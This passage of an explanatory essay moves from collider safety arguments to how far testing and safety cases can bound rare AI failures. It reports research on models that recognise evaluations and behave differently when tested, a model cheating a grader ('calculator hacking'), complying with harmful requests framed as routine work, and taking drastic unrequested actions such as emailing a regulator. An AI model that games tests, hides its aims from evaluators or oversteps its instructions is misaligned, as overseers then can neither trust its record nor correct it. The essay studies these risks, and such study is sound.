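Still, Kent objected that Brookhaven had not relied on theory alone when it originally made its case to the public. He quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who had written in *Nature*, "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". People wanted evidence from nature so that they would not have to rely on the theorists being right. Even a theoretical argument that rules out disaster completely leaves some risk, because the argument may be wrong.

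### The chance that the argument is wrong

Argument failure occurs when a safety argument is wrong because of a false premise, a wrong model or a calculation error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include it in a risk estimate. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. A safety report can give only *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but the people deciding about the machine need *P*(*X*), the probability of disaster whether or not the argument is sound.

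The argument must be either sound or unsound, so the two possibilities add up:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* and *A*) + *P*(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule to each term gives

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and an unsound argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound adds 10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999, or just under one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is unsound adds 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that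 the argument is wrong. Reducing the reported risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

The total depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be if the argument were unsound. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of argument failure at one in a thousand:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
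| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flawed safety argument can still reach a true conclusion. Even if the calculation of how fast a black hole would grow inside a white dwarf were wrong, the LHC could produce a dangerous black hole only if all the other speculative conditions held. Many mistakes are also smaller than the safety margin, such as the tenfold difference between CERN's two counts of how many times nature has already run the equivalent of the LHC's programme.

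Doubt about a safety argument could lower the estimate of an ordinary risk as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by far more. Applying the formula doesn't mean ruling out every action. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that even dropping a pencil might somehow end the world, and answer that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is equally likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even with a 90% chance that the method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example would rise to about one in ten million.

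### How often do such arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues divide argument failure into errors of theory, model and calculation. An argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose, so

*P*(*A*) = *P*(theory adequate) × *P*(model adequate, given the theory) × *P*(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a failure in theory: nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of the model. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had neglected how much one form of lithium would add. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

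*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes how one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, said that the engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces", and that four engineering reviews had missed it too.

Ord and colleagues estimate the rate of such failures from how often journals retract papers. In a large biomedical database, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz needed around 30 steps to reach their bound. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance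 of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the risk they reported.

These rates are a rough guide at best. Ord and colleagues admit that physics may have fewer errors than medicine, and most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion. But a flawed paper that nobody looks at closely will never be retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher.

Kent's paper shows how easily a mistake can go unnoticed. His doubled figures passed a journal's review and stood for more than a decade, although the paper was about other people's errors with the same numbers. His 2015 correction seems to contain another mistake. He says that the Moon's survival cannot support a bound better than the revised one, 1 in 100,000, multiplied by e<sup>−1</sup>. He gives the result as 1 in 36,788, but it is about 1 in 272,000. Johnson repeated the step for the first version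 and got 1 in 3,679 instead of about 1 in 27,000. Both men were checking these numbers with unusual care, though neither mistake affects their arguments.

### Several arguments instead of one

A second argument helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose that two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and that the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is then one in a million. If the chance of disaster when every argument fails is 1 in 1,000, argument failure adds one in a billion to the total risk, compared with one in a million if there is only one argument.

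Multiplying the arguments' chances of failure is valid only if they do not share a weakness. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. If both arguments used the same measurement of cosmic rays, and that measurement had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being badly wrong, the chance of both failing would be at least 1 in 10,000, however careful the rest of the work. Kent warned of this problem in the safety case for RHIC, where the bounds from the Moon and the stars relied on some theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory might weaken the bounds too.

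The two RHIC bounds also had different weak points, and each team pointed out a problem in the other's work. Kent found a gap in the argument from the stars. Strangelets that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could be dangerous on Earth yet leave hardly any trace in the stars.

Ord and colleagues praised the LHC black-hole paper by Giddings and Mangano for building its case in layers, so that the argument from white dwarfs remains even if those about decay and electric charge fail, but they did not think this settled the matter. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15%. They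 thought it overly bold to assume a chance that low without a substantive reason.

There are reasons to think disaster would be unlikely even if the safety argument failed. The hazard depends on several speculative conditions, and observations of very different kinds of object all point to the same conclusion. A chance of disaster well below 0.15% in that case seems plausible to me, but this is a judgement, not a calculation. Kent's limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> would be much harder to meet. If the argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, the chance of disaster given that failure would have to be below one in a trillion, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could support such a number.

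### Evidence that only survivors can collect

Some of the natural evidence has another weakness, which the physicists had overlooked. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out that people can never observe that their own planet was destroyed. Suppose some natural process sterilised a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. Nearly every planet would be dead, but anyone still alive would see that their own planet had always survived. Because of this observation selection effect, the Earth's long survival does not show that such disasters are rare.

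Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoid the selection effect by looking at objects whose destruction people would have survived to notice. Astronomers can still detect the masses of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune, so none of them has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Many stars are older than 10 billion years. The selection effect does not apply to these observations unless the destruction of another planet would also have destroyed the Earth.

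Vacuum decay, the spread of a bubble of more stable space, needs a different treatment because the bubble would expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy something else before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles destroy regions of space at an average rate of one every τ years, the chance that a region survives for a time *t* is e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. When τ is short, few regions last long enough to form late planets, so most observers live on early ones. The Earth formed rather late, and by comparing its date with a model of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

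To apply this to colliders, they used the RHIC report's figure that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. Dividing one in a billion per year by 1,000 gives a bound of 10<sup>−12</sup> per year for accelerators.

Kent criticised the first version of the argument in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. A strangelet can destroy a planet only after it forms. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, early and late planets are equally likely to last the few billion years that observers need, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes, and their revised version relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay, where a bubble would destroy a region whether or not it contained a planet. Kent's other objection, which still applies to the revision, is that under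 sufficiently cautious assumptions the RHIC report supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000. This weakens the bound to 10<sup>−10</sup> per year.

Ord and colleagues treat the selection effect as a proven flaw in the RHIC safety case that went unnoticed for five years while the machine ran. Their criticism is fair for vacuum decay but less damaging for strangelets and black holes. The main evidence on those two risks came from the survival of the Moon, distant stars and white dwarfs, most of which could have disappeared without the observers being destroyed too.

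### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

All these estimates depend on how hard the reviewers looked for mistakes. Johnson cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who noted that every member of Busza's panel either planned to take part in RHIC or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. One of them, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question "absurd" in a student newspaper and said Brookhaven's director had to take it seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation. The other team also had a connection, since CERN was planning a similar experiment that a delay at RHIC might have affected.

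The LHC reviewers were at least as close to their machine. All five members of the safety group, including Mangano, came from CERN's theory division, and Giddings already had approval for a visiting post there. In 2010 John Ellis, another member, told *Physics World* that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", although he added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid. CERN's chief scientific officer had said in 2007 that officials had been told to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small.

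A stake in the result makes argument failure more likely, because people check welcome results less thoroughly and a long argument contains many choices that could go either way. It does not make an argument false, and anyone can check a published calculation. Ord and colleagues note that protesters who want to find a danger are open to the same bias. Independent experts are hard to find, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. Even Kent, who exposed the worst errors in the RHIC papers, did that work partly with CERN's financial support.

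Kent wanted laboratories to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of criticism between them.

RHIC's later history shows why a single review at the start may not be enough. Busza and colleagues based their bounds on 200 billion gold collisions over ten years, and such bounds loosen in direct proportion to the number of collisions. According to Johnson, Brookhaven then upgraded the machine to produce many times more collisions than it was designed for, added uranium nuclei, which are heavier than gold, and was still running it in its fifteenth year. He wrote in 2016 that nobody had reassessed the safety of the changed programme, although the LHC reviewers had used RHIC's data in 2008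 to test some of the original assumptions.

When Johnson and a colleague asked about this in 2014, physicists at Brookhaven answered that the collisions so far had caused "no issue". That is good evidence against an immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence against a strangelet that grows slowly inside the Earth. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz thought such a strangelet might take years, centuries or far longer to have any visible effect.

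## How much can testing show about how rarely an AI will fail?

Physicists at Brookhaven cited a clean record when they said that RHIC's collisions had so far caused "no issue". AI developers rely on the same kind of evidence when they give a model many test tasks and see no serious failure. Engineers studying aircraft software worked out decades ago that a clean record proves little about very rare failures. AI is even harder to test, because people use it in situations that nobody tried beforehand and because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

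### The rule of three

The earlier calculation, in which a thousand clean trials excluded failure rates above about 0.3%, works for any large number of independent trials. After *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a system with failure rate *p* has a chance of roughly e<sup>−*np*</sup> of a clean record, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. After 300 clean operations, a surgeon can claim a complication rate below 1%, but not a rate of zero.

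The bound is about three times higher than the best guess, which is close to 1/*n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. For example, a new system with 100 clean tests has a bound of 3% and a best guess of 1%. Someone who used the bound as the estimate would prefer an older system known to fail 2% of the time.

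The rule also applies only to the underlying failure rate. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) points out that people have wrongly taken the rule to mean that a future series of trials should contain at most three failures.

### One failure in a billion hours

The one-in-a-billion limit for airliners appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. It applies to each kind of failure that would kill several people. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives such a limit from a goal of less than one fatal accident in 10 million hours. If an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could cause one, each must happen less than once in a billion hours on average. The limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a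 10% chance of at least one case of a given kind of failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives this calculation.

By the rule of three, testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this rate. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 34 years on 10,000 units running day and night.

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

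Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and extended the trend in their failure rates as programmers removed bugs. On that trend, finding just the last bug that had to be removed for a program to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down so much because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

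Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has even odds of lasting another 1,000. To have even odds of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion. Strong prior knowledge can make up for a shorter test, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge rather than from the test. In one example, an observer who is willing to test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds that the program will last a million, must have believed in essentially those odds before testing began. Collider physicists had well-tested laws to justify a strong prior belief, but nobody has comparable laws for what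 a trained AI model will do.

Engineers can build reliable hardware from unreliable parts because separate parts seldom fail at the same moment. Identical copies of a program share every bug, but separate teams could write different versions and use the majority output. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, at least two would fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that inputs that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for the others. Such common-cause failures could also affect an AI monitor trained on much the same data as the AI it watches.

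Aviation regulators use more than testing to meet their target. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests may be impossible for complex systems, and lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined development process. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and generally does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient by itself. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, the one-in-a-billion requirement for civil aircraft did not cover software faults.

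### Ten million clean tests of an AI

Some systems are easier to test because tests can run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli found that if a program has to act only once a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough to meet their target. AI developers have a similar advantage when they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and each copy finishes a task much faster than a person would.

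Suppose a developer gives a model ten million test tasks and sees no serious failure. The failure rate is then below 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. If people then give the model a billion tasks a day, this bound still allows up to 300 serious failures daily. The best guess would be about 100. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a serious failure.

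An AI system cannot be run long enough to show, from its record alone, that the worst outcomes are sufficiently rare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives, as an illustrative target, a probability below 1 in 10 million per year that an AI system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Supporting that target with a clean record alone would take 30 million years of the system's full use. The paper's sketch of a safety case relies instead on the argument that the system lacks the capabilities needed to cause such an event.

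These calculations also assume that the developer notices every failure. If the graders catch only half of them, the bound doubles, and ten million tests with no detected failures are compatible with as many as 600 failures a day. A wrong output is usually easy to define for software that controls a valve, but a long legal memo or a thousand lines of code can contain a serious mistake that neither a person nor another model spots.

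### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three treats the test tasks as a random sample of the tasks the system will meet in use. This may not hold under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in which people train or test a system and those in which they use it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

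Even a small difference between the tasks tested and the tasks met in use can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose one task in a million is of a kind the developer never tested, and the model always fails on it. At a billion tasks a day, this adds 1,000 failures a day, and more tests of the familiar kinds would never reveal them. Yampolskiy and Fox feared that an advanced AI would meet challenges no human had seen, which no test set could have included.

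OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their main predictions before looking at the actual rates.

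Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, especially in the tools the model could use. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

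These are good results for failures that happen often enough to be counted. But the method was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 0.003%, so in a billion tasks a day, 30,000 cases could go undetected. It also depends on next month's conversations resembling last month's, and people would probably use a much more capable model differently.

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. Unless someone can show that a change was harmless, the count of trials without failure has to start again. AI developers regularly retrain and replace their models, and a self-improving AI would change itself as part of its normal operation.

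### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a particle collision, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a clean test record doesn't show how often it will fail in ordinary use.

The early evidence was mostly anecdotal. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task, and that researchers found Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same ability in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models' internal signals distinguished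 tests from ordinary use more clearly as the models got larger, following a power law. If that trend continues, the most capable models will be the hardest to test.

A model can also distinguish testing from real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said it was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activations between the paired prompts and used the resulting direction as a probe. They then tested whether the probe could separate real user messages from the questions in an honesty test. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

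Yet the models rarely mentioned it. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to the honesty test from each model and had another model check them for signs of awareness. It found no signs in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. They had told it to choose the lower category when in doubt, so it may have missed some hints.

A silent model may therefore still have noticed the test, but the experiment does not prove that these models did. Questions in an honesty test differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, and the probe may have picked up some of those differences. The probe's scores also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, and for most of the models they were no more accurate than scores from a random direction. There is better evidence that the signal has some effect, because Heidari and colleagues made remarks about being tested more common in three of the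 four models they tried by pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side.

Models' remarks that they suspect a test have alone been enough to interfere with real assessments already. Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model had so often talked about being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

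### Making tests harder to recognise

Many safety tests now use one AI model to audit another. In Petri, an auditing tool, the auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results whenever the tested model uses a tool. Small inconsistencies can reveal that the scenario is invented. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models voiced suspicion in 17 to 21% of cases in one earlier set of audits.

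Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two remedies. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each move, a copy of the tested model explains what looks artificial about them, and the auditor continues with the most convincing one. DISH, which is for coding tasks, places the tested model inside the same software that programmers use with it, so that its instructions and tools look genuine.

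To measure the effect, they showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. The table shows how often it chose the audit.

| Model tested | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
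| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, and in coding tasks the combination worked better than either alone. Still, every figure is far below 50%. Comparing two transcripts side by side is easier than noticing a test while taking it, so these figures probably overstate how often a model would notice a test unprompted, while voiced suspicion understates it. The gains from critique refinement may be somewhat inflated, because copies of the same model helped refine the audits and then judged them. But voiced suspicion, which other models measured, also fell.

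The realistic audits elicited different misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 refused the openly harmful requests typical of ordinary audits, but it complied when the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, often after its reasoning had identified the problem. Ordinary audits alone would have missed this. However, the realistic audits were less focused on the behaviour they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Using the same computing power to run longer audits instead produced worse misbehaviour, but in less realistic scenarios.

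Using real material avoids some of these problems. Williams and colleagues report that their replayed conversations triggered signs of evaluation awareness about as often as real traffic did, and far less often than traditional tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of real coding work by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a strange task makes a model suspicious, it will do so in real use too, so the test remains fair, but suspicion caused by a fake environment distorts the result.

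Researchers might instead try to correct for awareness by changing the model's internal activations so that it responds to every test as if it were real use. The results of Heidari and colleagues give little reason to rely on this yet. Pushing activations towards the "real user" side did not consistently reduce mentions of testing, which were already rare. Strong pushes in either direction could damage the answers, and at some settings one model returned nothing.

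In principle, the statistics can be corrected for tests that the model recognises. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, only the remaining tenth count. Ten million clean tests are then equivalent to one million, and the bound rises from 300 failures a day to 3,000. But this correction requires knowing how many tests the model recognised, and it assumes that the others resemble ordinary use. A scheming model might also misbehave only when it has strong evidence that the situation is real, in which case hardly any test would count.

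### What testing does establish

Testing is good at finding common failures. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 tasks under test conditions, the chance that 10,000 independent tests show no failures is about 1 in 22,000. A developer can therefore find and reduce the failures that most users would encounter, even though testing cannot measure how often the rarest ones occur.

Testing can also show whether a new model is better or worse than the last. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the kinds of disallowed content where they could compare methods, their predictions were right 92% of the time, against 54% for those based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But their method predicted the exact rates in GPT-5.4 no better overall than assuming that nothing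 had changed since the previous model.

A single failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model never does something. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have exposed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before its release. But one observed failure does not show how often the behaviour will occur in use, and an artificial test can provoke behaviour that real situations rarely would. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing it had found. In more realistic audits, where nobody had bluntly ordered it to stand down and it could still reach a responsible person, it raised its concerns through the normal channels.

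## What evidence do AI developers offer, and how has it held up?

A model can pass every test and still fail in rare cases, so AI developers also offer evidence such as what they know about the model's training and how well their safeguards work. Some now try to organise all this evidence into a safety case, as the nuclear power and aviation industries do.

### From claim to evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries had long relied on detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that companies could follow every rule without assessing the safety of the whole system.

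Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim to be proved, for instance, that the risk of a stated harm is below some limit. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that together imply it. The evidence supports the smaller claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise, which is close to the rule Yudkowsky adopted for himself in 2002.

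Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their claim. If a model fails at a hacking task fifty times in a row, then to conclude that it cannot do the task, the developer must also argue that the testers gave it suitable tools and that the model performed as well as it could. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template that supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but does not explain why that evidence is enough.

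Scope matters just as much for a system that changes. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and software, and for some further training. If a model improves more than that, the developer has to write a new case. A self-improving AI might exceed that limit before anyone had finished reviewing the old case.

Nobody has much data on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, while some critics think they create false confidence because good ones are hard to write or review.

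### Inability, safeguards and trust

A developer can argue that an AI system is unable to cause a harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. All three arguments appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.)

Anthropic's argument about biological weapons rests partly on the limits of Opus 5.5. The company accepts that the model could help someone make a known weapon, but argues that it couldn't help make a new one because it still has several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below that threshold. For hacking, the company relies on safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

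Only this last rating is a claim about alignment. A model that would poison a city's water supply if it could is not aligned, even though it might be safe for now because it lacks the skill or cannot get out of its test environment.

The claim that a model is trustworthy is also the hardest of the three to support. Testers can check a safeguard by attacking it, and an inability by giving the model every possible help and seeing whether it still fails, although a model might fail on purpose. Trustworthiness has no comparable worst-case test, because a model that hides its aims would give the same answers as a trustworthy one for as long as it had a reason to hide them. The claim also has to hold in situations that nobody has tried.

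Developers would therefore prefer to argue that their models are unable to cause harm, but this argument gets weaker as models improve. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought it could work for the systems of the time. For much more capable ones, they wrote that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of such systems".

Anthropic's inability argument about AI research is already in doubt. The company says its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is close to that threshold, and its confidence interval extends to 2.8. When Anthropic took a similar position on its newer Mythos 5.2 in November, the blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's result ruled out any confidence in that position. The estimate applies to a different internal model, so it doesn't settle the question.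 He also complained that Anthropic never explains what biology result would have crossed its threshold.

### What "low" rests on

Anthropic measures alignment mainly with an automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 scored better than any previous model. It was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to the audit. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards.

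For the outside check, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR states that it did not assess the model's alignment.

A good audit score describes behaviour in simulations, and Anthropic needs several more steps to get from there to a statement about catastrophe. The card takes its rating from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which makes eight claims:

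| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Strong abilities to act covertly | unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | low |
| Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | likely to be mitigated |
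| Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| Analysis of the possible threats | sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | low |

The third claim matters a great deal because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had bad aims in nearly every situation and nobody knew.

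Anthropic supports that claim with four judgements. It considers hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it deliberately designed adversarial training. It also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that training these particular models produced such misalignment, and "unlikely" that the misalignment is present given the alignment tests. From these it concludes that hidden pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

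Combining weaker judgements into a stronger one is reasonable if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and someone starts from even odds. Four independent pieces of evidence, two of each strength, would reduce the probability to about 0.6%. If all four reflected the same information, the probability would be about 15%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models also came partly from alignment tests, so if models recognise tests and behave better in them, both the test results and the evidence from earlier models will look too good.

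Similar made-up numbers illustrate how far "low" is from a risk bound. If there were a 1% chance that a model had hidden, pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would stop a resulting catastrophe 65% of the time, a risk of 0.35% would remain. This would meet Buhl and colleagues' illustrative target of one in 10 million per year only if such a model had less than about a 1 in 35,000 chance of both attempting a catastrophe within the year and being able to cause one. Present models may meet that condition, but the argument would then again rest on their inability to cause a catastrophe.

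Anthropic itself lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. Each would weaken several of the eight claims. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

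Anthropic's argument became more cautious between February and August. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) included the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", but by August the corresponding claim was that such misalignment was very unlikely.

### Reading internal states

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle provide evidence that a model's behaviour cannot. If researchers could read a model's aims directly, they could distinguish a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave. None of the eight claims in the August report is about reading a model's aims in this way, though doing so could strengthen the judgement that Anthropic bases on its alignment tests.

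Present methods fall well short of this. Heidari and colleagues built probes to detect when a model recognizes a test, but even these may have been picking up differences in style. A probe for bad aims would be even harder to check, because researchers have no confirmed examples of hidden aims that arose during ordinary training. They can plant a hidden aim and look for it, but a planted aim might look different inside the model from one that arose naturally.

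Developers make more use of chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that leaves the intention out. Someone monitoring these notes still can't see any reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

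On 28 September, six days after the release of Opus 5.5, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, an earlier stage of development in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such training of their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

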